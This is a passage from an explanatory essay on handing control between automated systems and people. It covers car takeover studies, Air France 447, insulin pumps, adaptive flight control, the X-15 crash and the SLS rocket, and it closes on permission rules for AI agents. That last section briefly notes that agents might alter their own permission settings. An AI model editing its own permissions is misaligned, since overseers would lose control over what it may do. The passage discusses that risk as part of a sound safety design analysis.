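A proof covers only the hazards in its model. The speed limit of 17.7 metres per second assumes that anything hidden in the fog is stationary. If another car is coming the other way in the same lane and both brake equally hard, each has only 20 metres to stop, and the safe speed falls to 11.9 metres per second. No speed limit based on visibility accounts for a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead.

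The fallback can cause harm in situations its designers did not consider. Tandon and colleagues' list includes an October 2023 incident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a driverless Cruise car then ran her over. The car stopped after the collision, but then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath it. Pulling over is normally safer than standing in a lane, but here the safest action was to stay still.

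The switch also depends on accurate information about the machine and its surroundings. If the car's sensors miss a person 30 metres away, it will calculate its stopping distance correctly but overestimate the room it has to stop. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors inevitably carry over into the scene description that later checks rely on. The delivery robot had a mild version of this problem. When it averaged its path over a long stretch, it could underestimate a sharp bend, and when it used a short stretch, noise triggered unnecessary interventions.

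Designers can guard against such errors with wider margins, but switching too readily removes the benefit of the capable controller. If the simple controller drives most of the time, the owner has paid for a neural network but gets the performance of a basic path-follower. People may also turn off a safety system that interferes too often.

For a car, excessive caution can also increase danger, because each needless stop in traffic carries a risk. If each such stop had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, one stop every ten hours would alone reach the European example limit of one death per ten million hours.

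## Handing control to a person

A driverless car can usually stop when conditions turn bad, but an airliner has to keep flying, and someone with diabetes still needs insulin when an automatic pump loses its sensor. When stopping isn't an option, a person takes over, but they will do better than the machine only if they can act in time and understand what has gone wrong.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why handing control to a person is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a chemical plant, an operator may watch the controls for months and then have to deal with an emergency because the designers could not work out how to automate the response.

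By the time an operator has to take over, their skills may have faded. An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves when they don't use that knowledge. Watching doesn't keep them well informed either, because people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

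Even a well-practised operator needs time to find out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. This supports Bainbridge's worry about knowledge more than her worry about manual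 skill. But Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise automatic systems were relying on skills they had learned through manual control, which later generations may never acquire.

### Seconds to take the wheel

Researchers have measured handovers most often in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the car's request or the appearance of a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

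Comparisons within the studies show what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

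The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover may be a careful one, while a fast one may involve dangerously hard braking or steering. Drivers improve after a single repetition, which suggests that many experiments overestimate how well people take over, since most of them tested the same drivers under several conditions. In real traffic, a driver's first takeover may come after months of uneventful trips.

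A designer also has to plan for slow drivers. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds, and that a minority of slow ones raise the average to about 2.8 (a log-normal distribution). With seven seconds' warning, a common choice in experiments, about 2% of drivers would take over too late, compared with about 0.3% with ten seconds' warning. In a fleet with 10,000 handovers a day, that means about 200 late takeovers with seven seconds' warning and 28 with ten.

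The real figures could be worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot show how much warning is safe, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and only five of the studies used real cars.

### Seconds to understand the road

A driver can hold the wheel without knowing why the car has handed over control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time until they deliberately steer or brake varies much more.

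The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports tests of 97 drivers in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each driver made eight motorway trips. On some trips, the car approached roadworks at 68 miles per hour and the driver had to slow down. On others, it was moving at 37 miles per hour in congestion that then cleared, and the driver had to speed up. Before the handover, the drivers watched a film, played Tetris on a phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing in particular.

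Drivers took over after three to five seconds on average, whatever they had been doing. The slowest took 24.4 seconds, although the rules for automated lane keeping allow ten. Many drivers took control without fully stopping what they were doing. At UCL, only 12% of the Tetris players fully stopped the game and put the phone away. Drivers rarely checked their mirrors, and 16.6% of participants at UCL and 10.4% at Loughborough failed to reach a suitable speed within 30 seconds.

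The exact delays are less reliable, because the two sites gave very different results. After a word puzzle, drivers approaching roadworks at UCL took an average of 17.3 seconds to slow down once they could see the speed-limit sign, compared with 4.7 seconds at Loughborough. The sites used different simulators and procedures. At Loughborough, drivers said "Ready to drive" and a researcher then gave them control. But at both sites, some drivers took over quickly and then drove at the wrong speed.

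### Students and professionals

Other experiments test whether people cope worse with a machine's failure when it had been doing more of the work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 studies of tasks such as monitoring a process or controlling drones. They ranked the versions of each system by how much they automated, then correlated this ranking with people's performance.

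In a meta-analysis, more automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). The correlation after failure was much stronger (−0.90) where the more automated system chose actions instead of only analysing information. However, that figure appears to come from only two studies, and most participants in the meta-analysis were students.

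Professionals may do better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that people doing another complex control task felt less burdened with more automation, even during disruptions.

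Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer that guided the crews kept working. A working computer could well help crews manage a broken valve. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings were consistent with the lumberjack effect.

This objection matters for conditional delegation because a handover means the automation has stopped doing its job. The nuclear results are a good reason to keep automated help running after a person takes charge, but they are weak evidence that a crew would cope if it stopped.

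### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disengaged. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

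One of the two copilots took the controls almost at once. The procedure for unreliable airspeed calls for holding the nose angle and engine power at known settings. Instead, the copilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disengaged. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

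The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute. In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the data as invalid. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again.

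The crash closely fits Bainbridge's argument, since the crew took control within seconds but never understood that the aircraft had stalled. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same type of aircraft and landed safely, so the crash doesn't show that pilots are generally a poor fallback. But for that first minute, a simple controller that held the nose and engines steady might have been a better fallback than a surprised pilot.

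### Insulin pumps that hand over too often

Pilots may go years without a serious handover, but users of early automated insulin pumps faced handovers often. The MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, measured glucose under the skin and adjusted the background flow of insulin every five minutes. It left automatic mode when glucose stayed too high for too long, or when the user did not resolve a problem such as a missing sensor reading. The pump then delivered insulin at preset rates, and the user had to make any corrections. To restart automatic mode, the user often had to prick a finger and enter a blood reading.

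In *Six Months of Hybrid Closed Loop in the Real-World* (2020), Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults who used the pump. The participants used automatic mode 66% of the time in the first month but 51% in the sixth, and about 30% stopped using it within six months. In a one-year study by Rayhan Lal and colleagues (2019), a third of the 79 people who started automatic mode stopped using it, and most of them blamed the sensor.

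Some of these exits from automatic mode came when glucose was already high and the user most needed help, possibly in the middle of the night. The frequent alarms and finger pricks also led people to stop using the mode altogether, so they lost its benefits even on ordinary days.

Later devices reduced the number of handovers. Tandem's Control-IQ used a sensor that needed no routine finger pricks, and the system resumed automatic control without user action when a lost signal returned. In a six-month trial by Sue Brown and colleagues (2019), its users spent a median of 90% of the time in automatic mode. The MiniMed 780G, a successor to the 670G, left automatic mode in fewer situations. A 2022 study by its manufacturer, Medtronic, found that 4,120 early users spent an average of 94% of the time in automatic mode. These groups differed from the young people in Berget's study, so better design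 may explain only part of the improvement.

### Ways to improve a handover

An earlier warning is the most obvious remedy. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

Drivers in the compared studies took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warnings left a further 6 seconds. If a warning comes too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm, and beyond a certain point the extra time no longer makes the takeover safer.

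Early warnings work best when the car can predict where it will leave the conditions in which it is permitted to drive itself. *When there is no rush to take over* examines takeover requests given in several stages before a freeway exit, which let drivers prepare at their own pace. A car cannot give the same notice of a crash hidden behind a bend.

Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, tested three ways for drivers to take control in an emergency. Thirty drivers in a simulator travelled at 110 kilometres per hour (68 miles per hour) towards two crashed cars that they could see only from 150 metres away, or about five seconds. Some had to take over with the pedals, others with the steering wheel or a button. The pedals generally gave faster and safer takeovers. Drivers with the button took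 longest and came closest to a collision, probably because they had to press it before they could brake. Only ten drivers used each method in the emergency, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Even with good controls, a driver may not have enough time to respond if the car can't see far ahead. If the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes after 2.72 seconds, it travels 83 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 5 m/s², it would then hit the crashed cars at about 36 miles per hour unless the driver steered around them. If the car brakes by itself after half a second, it stops in about 109 metres, with 41 metres to spare. In an emergency like this, the car should therefore start braking at once and let the driver take over later.

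*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that drivers who could see what the car had detected switched off the automation less often than drivers who could not, and took over just as quickly when asked. Displaying this information could prevent some unnecessary handovers in cities, where drivers may not know whether the car has detected a hazard.

Practice also helps, although the one-second gain in Zhang and colleagues' analysis came within a single experiment and may not last for months. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. It also ordered training in stalls and other upsets, which became compulsory in 2019. Fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether this worked.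 A simulator also can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

Another option is to leave more of the routine decisions to people. The lumberjack studies suggest that people recover better from a failure if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But this gives up some of the benefit of automation when nothing fails, so it makes most sense where failures are common or severe.

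Remote helpers can be more alert than a driver who has been watching a film, and a company can train them and give them regular practice. They still need time to understand the scene, and one emergency can overload them all. They are therefore more useful for advising a car that has already stopped than for steering one away from a crash.

### When a person is the better fallback

Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops and what a shutdown costs. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure leaves only seconds to act, the machine needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the harm would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. People can take over when they have several minutes to work out what is happening. If they have less time, they need a well-rehearsed response to gain more.

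A person is most useful when they have information the machine lacks. Pressure on a glucose sensor can cause a false low reading, and someone who has been sleeping on theirs may realise that this explains a sudden low. A remote assistant may interpret a police officer's gestures better than a stopped car can. In both cases, the person can check before acting while the machine keeps things reasonably safe.

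A person may be a poor fallback if the machine hands over without warning. An organisation should therefore test how well its staff handle an unexpected problem after hours of uneventful automation, and compare the results with those of an automatic stop. Testing alert volunteers on their fifth practice run would probably make people look like a better fallback than they are.

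## Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller can sometimes keep running a machine in unfamiliar conditions, instead of handing over control, by changing its own settings as it measures how the machine behaves. Aircraft designers wanted such controllers in the 1950s because a fast aircraft responds differently in thin and thick air, so a setting that suits one altitude may be too weak or too strong at another.

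The usual design has two feedback loops. The inner loop moves the aircraft's control surfaces. The outer loop compares the aircraft's response to a command with the desired response, which a reference model simulates, and adjusts the inner loop's settings to reduce the difference.

### The MIT rule

In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule for the outer loop, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. If θ is the controller's setting and e is the machine's output minus the model's, the rule is:

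rate of change of θ = −γ × e × (change in e per unit change in θ)

If the error is positive and a higher θ would increase it, the rule lowers θ. The number γ determines how fast θ changes. Engineers train neural networks on the same principle, by changing each setting in the direction that reduces the squared error.

The MIT rule can fail because machines take time to respond. Someone adjusting an unfamiliar shower may keep turning the tap towards hot while the water is still cold, then get scalded and turn it too far back. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the rule can likewise become unstable if the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting is long enough.

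A small invented example shows when this happens. A motor moves a control surface to position y in response to a command r:

y″ + y′ + y = kθr

Here y′ is the surface's speed, y″ is its acceleration, and k is the motor's strength, which the designer doesn't know. The reference model is the same equation with kθ equal to 1, so the right setting is θ = 1/k. For a steady command, the MIT rule becomes θ′ = −γre, if γ absorbs the unknown k. The adjustments then settle only if:

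γ × k × r² < 1

With k = 1 and γ = 0.1, a command of 2 gives a product of 0.4, and the surface settles. A command of 4 gives a product of 1.6, and the oscillations keep growing. A pilot who tested this controller only with gentle manoeuvres would not discover the instability.

### Lyapunov's method

The repair used the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed in 1892 how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. His method is to find a quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and that never increases over time. For a marble rolling in a bowl, this quantity is its energy, which friction reduces until the marble rests at the bottom.

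In the 1960s, researchers began to use the method to design adaptation rules. They chose the quantity first and then looked for a rule that would keep it from rising. For the control surface, it could be:

V = 1.5e² + ee′ + (e′)² + (k/γ)(θ − 1/k)²

The first three terms measure how far the surface is from the model, and the last measures how wrong the setting is. The derivation has three steps:

1. If the setting were correct, the first three terms would fall at the rate e² + (e′)².
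2. A wrong setting adds 2kr(θ − 1/k)(e/2 + e′) to their rate of change, which may make them rise.
3. The rule θ′ = −γr(e/2 + e′) makes the last term change by exactly the opposite amount, so the two cancel.

This leaves V′ = −e² − (e′)², so V cannot rise, whatever the size of the command. Unlike the MIT rule, the new rule responds to the error's rate of change as well as its size, so it starts to reverse its adjustment before the surface overshoots.

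### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the designer knows the form of the machine's equation and the direction the motor pushes. If k were negative, the rule would adjust the setting in the wrong direction. The proof also assumes that k is constant. If a motor suddenly loses half its strength, V jumps and has to fall again, and the machine may break before it settles. Slow changes cause smaller errors, which the controller has time to correct.

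The proof shows that the error disappears, but not that the controller finds the right settings. The controller can find them only if the signals vary enough to distinguish one explanation of the machine's behaviour from another, a condition called persistent excitation. For example, a controller whose command is always zero learns nothing about the motor, because the motor never has to move.

In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample showing how much these assumptions matter. Their controller had two settings, one for the command and one for feedback from the output. It was designed for a machine with a single lag of about one second, but the simulated machine also had two much faster lags, of about a fifteenth of a second, that a designer might ignore. The right feedback setting was 1, and the machine would have remained stable at settings up to about 17. With a steady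 command and a small oscillation in the measured output, the feedback setting drifted upwards until the machine became unstable.

The feedback setting drifts because the adaptation rule multiplies the error by the measured output, and both contain the oscillation. An oscillation multiplied by itself is positive on average, so it keeps pushing the setting in the same direction. The steady command doesn't stop this, because many pairs of settings give the same resting position. In this example, a feedback setting of 1 with a command setting of 1.5 has the same resting position as 10 with 10.5.

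Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy. One is to vary the command enough for the controller to keep learning, but doing this in a passenger aircraft could shake the people on board. In 1960, the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict between probing a system to learn about it and controlling it cautiously.

The other remedy is to change the adaptation rule. A designer can make it ignore errors no larger than the noise, limit the range of the settings, or add "leakage", which slowly pulls the settings back to default values. With leakage, the error may no longer fall to zero, but it stays within a bound that depends on the size of the disturbance.

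### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew at up to Mach 6.7 and 350,000 feet. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which Honeywell had developed before these stability proofs existed. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, describe how it set its gain, the strength of its response to an error:

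1. It filtered its own output for oscillations at frequencies where instability was likely to appear.
2. If the oscillations exceeded a threshold, it lowered the gain.
3. Otherwise, it raised the gain.

The gain therefore stayed as high as the aircraft could tolerate without oscillating. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as good as or better than the two aircraft with fixed settings, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. The designers also didn't need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. But the controller always worked close to instability.

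On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams was climbing through 85,000 feet in the X-15-3 when an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. It kept turning and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now diving upside down at Mach 4.7. Its adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation of fixed size, which prevented the aircraft from pulling out of the dive. The X-15 broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the only aerospace accident that killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

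Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its controller, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive. The controller's adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the fault, the aircraft completed its flight. The new controller was built on a well-designed fixed controller, accounted for how far the surfaces could move, and had a stability proof.

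From this, Dydek and colleagues concluded that a modern controller would have made all of the programme's nearly 200 flights safe. The simulation doesn't support a claim that strong. The 80% loss was an assumed effect of the electrical fault, and the simulation did not reproduce either the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre early in the flight or the recovery from the spin. It also replaced Adams with a simple program that steered the aircraft back towards its planned path and could not misread an instrument as a pilot can.

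A misread instrument has a large role in the other account of the accident. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) emphasise that failures of the electrical power, flight controls and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. NASA (2015) traces the electrical fault to an experiment in the right wing pod, whose off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage component. The motor had worked at lower altitudes, but in the thinner air at high altitude it arced and disturbed critical systems.

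Engineers had also modified one of Adams's flight instruments for a scientific experiment. It could show either roll or sideslip but did not indicate which. Each of the three X-15s had a different instrument panel and slightly different emergency procedures. Ground staff noticed problems but did not report them to Adams, because they assumed he understood the situation better than they did.

In both accounts, the limit cycle prevented a recovery at the end, but they differ over what a better controller could have achieved. A better controller might have held the heading despite the fault or pulled the aircraft out of the final dive. But if a misleading instrument leads the pilot to steer the wrong way, a controller that follows commands accurately will also take the aircraft the wrong way. The systems-level account explains the whole accident more convincingly because it covers the instruments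 and the people as well as the controller. The simulation is more useful for the narrower question of how an adaptive controller should cope with a damaged control surface.

The limit cycle had seemed harmless when engineers considered the flight controls alone, but it was fatal when combined with the other failures. Jeb Orr, who took part in NASA's review, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might never have found it. The reviewers used describing functions, an older method that approximates a nonlinear controller by its response to a regular oscillation and predicts when that oscillation will sustain itself.

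### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket of the Artemis moon programme, has an adaptive controller that uses the X-15's method of detecting oscillations, but much more cautiously. It is built on a conventional controller with settings that engineers have prepared for each stage of the flight. The adaptive part multiplies that controller's commands by a number, k, which stays near 1 in normal flight, so the adaptive part then has almost no effect.

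The engineers added it because rockets sometimes behave differently from their models. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Conestoga rocket lost in 1995. Its designers had misjudged the frequency at which it would bend. The controller reacted to the bending, kept swivelling the nozzles back and forth, and used up the hydraulic fluid that moved them.

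In simplified form, the multiplier changes as follows:

(1/c) × k′ = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

The constant c determines how quickly k responds, and Kₑ and Kₛ determine how much weight the first two terms have:

- **Kₑyₑ** raises k when the rocket departs from its reference model, for example because it is responding too sluggishly.
- **Kₛyₛ** lowers k when the steering commands contain rapid oscillations, which may come from bending or from fuel sloshing in the tanks. Engineers call this part the spectral damper.
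- **−(k − 1)** is leakage, which pulls k back towards 1 when the other terms are small.

If the first term is steady at 0.4 and the second at 0.1, k settles at 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the rocket responds 30% more strongly than it would under the conventional controller. If the trouble then passes and c is 0.5 per second, k falls to about 1.11 after two seconds and continues towards 1. The X-15's controller had no such default, and in calm conditions it raised its gain until something began to oscillate.

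The SLS multiplier also has hard limits, which were 0.5 and 2.0 in the early design. Engineers chose them because a conventional rocket controller normally has to remain stable if its gain halves or doubles. So a rocket that matched its model should remain controllable even if the adaptive part went wrong and k stuck at either limit.

This argument does not cover a multiplier that keeps changing. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes how NASA examined that case with the circle criterion, a stricter test of whether any pattern of changes within the limits could destabilise the rocket. The engineers also produced a Lyapunov proof for the error and leakage terms, after changing the design to fit the theory. No known proof technique covered the spectral damper, so they analysed it with describing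 functions, as the reviewers of the X-15 accident had done.

Testing the adaptive part was difficult because it does little under normal conditions. In NASA's standard simulations, which vary about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings, the conventional controller was sufficient by itself. Those simulations could show that the adaptive part did no harm, but not that it would help in an emergency. The engineers therefore doubled most of the variations and added 48 extreme cases. In one, the rocket's bending made the steering unstable. Without adaptation, the engine-steering mechanisms oscillated until they reached their failure limit. The adaptive part reduced k, and the mechanisms then lasted through the flight, although they exceeded their specification near the end.

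In a detailed simulation, the engineers also measured how far they could raise or lower the conventional controller's gain before the rocket became unstable. The adaptive part added an average of 5 decibels to this margin, so the gain could be wrong by a further factor of about 1.8. But it reduced the phase margin, which measures how much delay the rocket can tolerate, by about 5 degrees. The design guideline for phase margin is 30 degrees. The trade seems good because engineers understand the rocket's delays better than its bending.

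### From a fighter jet to Artemis I

In 2013, NASA tested the controller on an F/A-18 fighter. Software cancelled the aircraft's quick responses and made it pitch slowly, like a huge rocket. About 100 runs of roughly 70 seconds each covered normal flight, simulated faults and simulated bending. The controller also suppressed an oscillation in the aircraft's own structure that the engineers had deliberately destabilised.

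The rocket first flew on the uncrewed Artemis I mission on November 16, 2022. The multiplier generally stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further from 1 in yaw (side-to-side rotation) between about 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out unevenly. Engineers had expected this, and it stayed well inside the range they had predicted. The multiplier was more active in roll than they had predicted, probably because of friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel.

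Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptive part does not interfere when a rocket is flying normally. It provides little evidence about whether the adaptive part can save a rocket that is losing control, since that never happened on the flight. NASA has to rely on the extreme simulations and the F/A-18 tests for that evidence.

The adaptive part of the SLS controller, like the F-16's ground collision system, gains authority as conditions worsen, which reverses the simple rule of conditional delegation. Returning control to the conventional controller would not help, because that is what is failing. Conditions determine how much authority the adaptive part uses, but only within limits that engineers set before launch, and leakage removes its influence when the trouble passes. The X-15's controller also had a great deal of authority in bad conditions, but it had no stability proof or tested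 default to return to.

### When a pilot adapts too

NASA also considered letting astronauts steer the rocket by hand after the boosters separate. Hanson, Miller and colleagues, in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, report 25 F/A-18 runs in which two test pilots steered with the adaptive part on or off. The pilots and the adaptive part often worked against each other:

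1. A pilot corrected the aircraft's path with quick movements of the stick.
2. The spectral damper treated these movements as unwanted oscillations and lowered k.
3. The aircraft became more sluggish, so the pilot moved the stick harder.
4. This lowered k further, often to its limit of 0.5.

In three of four comparisons in normal conditions, the pilots had to work harder with the adaptive part on and followed the path less accurately. In one test with simulated failures, k swung between 0.5 and 2.0, which made the aircraft's response unpredictable. The same pilot then did better by steering more gently. Hanson and colleagues point out that people would probably take over only after a failure, when they naturally tend to steer more aggressively.

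The adaptive part did help in some cases. With adaptation off, one pilot's movements made the simulated fuel slosh violently, and the run ended after about 48 seconds with a simulated loss of the rocket. With it on, the same pilot finished the run. There were only two pilots and one or two attempts at most tests, so we can't tell from the results how often each outcome would occur. But the tests did reveal a serious design flaw, and Hanson and colleagues recommended against combining manual steering with the adaptive part until it was fixed. One solution would be to filter rapid movements out of the pilot's commands before they reach the controller.

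### One margin for several layers

The pilot and the adaptive controller were both changing how strongly the aircraft responded, and each change made the other's adjustments less appropriate. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study a similar problem in machines controlled by AI. Such a machine may adjust its settings, switch between controllers and wait for the results of a calculation, all at the same time. Eslami and Yu prove that these activities draw on a single stability margin. For the machine they simulated, the margin is:

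λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − ln(ν)/T

The first term, γ, is the rate at which disturbances die away when nothing else changes. (This γ has nothing to do with the speed of adaptation in the MIT rule.) The other terms reduce it:

- **Lρ** is the cost of adaptation, where ρ is its speed and L is how sensitive the machine is to it.
- **βτ** is the cost of delay, where τ is the total delay and β is the sensitivity to it.
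- **ln(ν)/T** is the cost of switching controllers every T seconds on average, when each switch can multiply the Lyapunov quantity by up to ν.

If λ is positive, the machine is stable. In the simulation, γ was 0.609, L was 0.8, β was 2.5 and ν was 2.2. The second column below gives the stable case that Eslami and Yu tested, and the third an invented case with the same machine:

| Cost | Speed 0.15, delay 0.03 s, a switch every 4 s | Speed 0.3, delay 0.1 s, a switch every 3 s |
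|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Delay | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Switching | 0.197 | 0.263 |
| Total | 0.392 | 0.753 |
| Margin left | 0.217 | −0.144 |

In the invented example, adaptation, delay and switching each use less than half of the available margin of 0.609. If a different team checked each one, all three could approve their own part even though the total exceeds the margin. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the total, and a team that wants faster adaptation may have to persuade another to switch controllers less often.

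A negative margin does not prove that the machine is unstable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Eslami and Yu call the sign of λ a reliable early indicator of instability, but they present only two cases with all three costs together, one clearly stable and one extreme, with a margin of −4.662. The simulation therefore does not show how accurate the formula is near zero. The formula's prediction was close in a simpler test with switching alone. It required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated machine became unstable at about that interval.

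The formula will be harder to use for a machine controlled by a large language model because, as Eslami and Yu acknowledge, limits for the sensitivities may be difficult to find. An engineer can still use the result as a warning that a slow answer from the model makes the machine less stable.

### Cars that learn on the road

A driverless car could also adapt in use, for example by continuing to train its neural network on the streets where it drives. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, covers changes to a vehicle's software after approval. It defines a software update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including changes to its configuration settings. The manufacturer must keep records of the software versions and assess whether an update affects any approved system before sending it out.

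These checks work well when a company decides to change the software. A car that retrained itself overnight would change without an update package, so nothing would prompt the manufacturer to assess the new version, and the car's safety case would still describe the old one.

Smaller adjustments are less of a problem. Engine controllers already correct the fuel mixture as parts wear, within programmed limits. A manufacturer could treat a self-adjusting brake as NASA treated the SLS multiplier, by fixing the permitted range before approval and testing the car across that range. This is practical for one number between 0.5 and 2.0, but nobody can test every combination of the millions of settings in a neural network. For a network, it is safer to collect data from the cars, retrain it at the company, test the new version and send it out as an update.

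## AI agents whose permissions follow conditions

A software agent built on a language model can send messages, change files and run almost any command a person could type, so engineers cannot test its every action as they could test the SLS multiplier across its whole range. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed giving such general systems an operational design domain, a definition of the conditions they are meant for, as driverless cars have. Developers had released general models without one, and Khlaaf argued that the number of possible uses made the models' risk impossible to assess.

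Choosing one use narrows the problem but doesn't solve it. A chess program starts with a complete list of legal moves. But as *Toward a Science of Intent* points out, an office agent told to "notify the customer" may be expected to draft a message, send it, or ask for approval first. Agents can also discover new tools while they work, and no central authority checks that a tool's description matches what it does.

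An agent's own actions can also change the conditions that its permissions depend on. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which coding agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because they might otherwise alter their own permission settings.

Three proposals from 2026 tie an agent's permissions to conditions, and an invented example shows how they differ. A company lets an agent restart stalled servers on quiet nights. During its busiest shopping week, in December, the company bans changes to its systems, which is called a change freeze. At 3 a.m. one night that week, a server stalls and something is renaming thousands of its files, which may mean that ransomware is encrypting them. A restart might interrupt the attack, but it would wipe the server's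 memory, which may hold traces of the attacker.

### Four tests and a rising threshold

The four tests in *Toward a Science of Intent* mark out a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action a belongs to it if:

Pr(a passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. For a restart on an ordinary night, the tests are:

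1. **Meaning:** does "restart stalled servers" cover this server?
2. **Evidence:** are the readings recent and from an approved source?
3. **Procedure:** has the agent saved the logs and tried any gentler repair first?
4. **Authority:** do the company's rules let this agent restart this server now?

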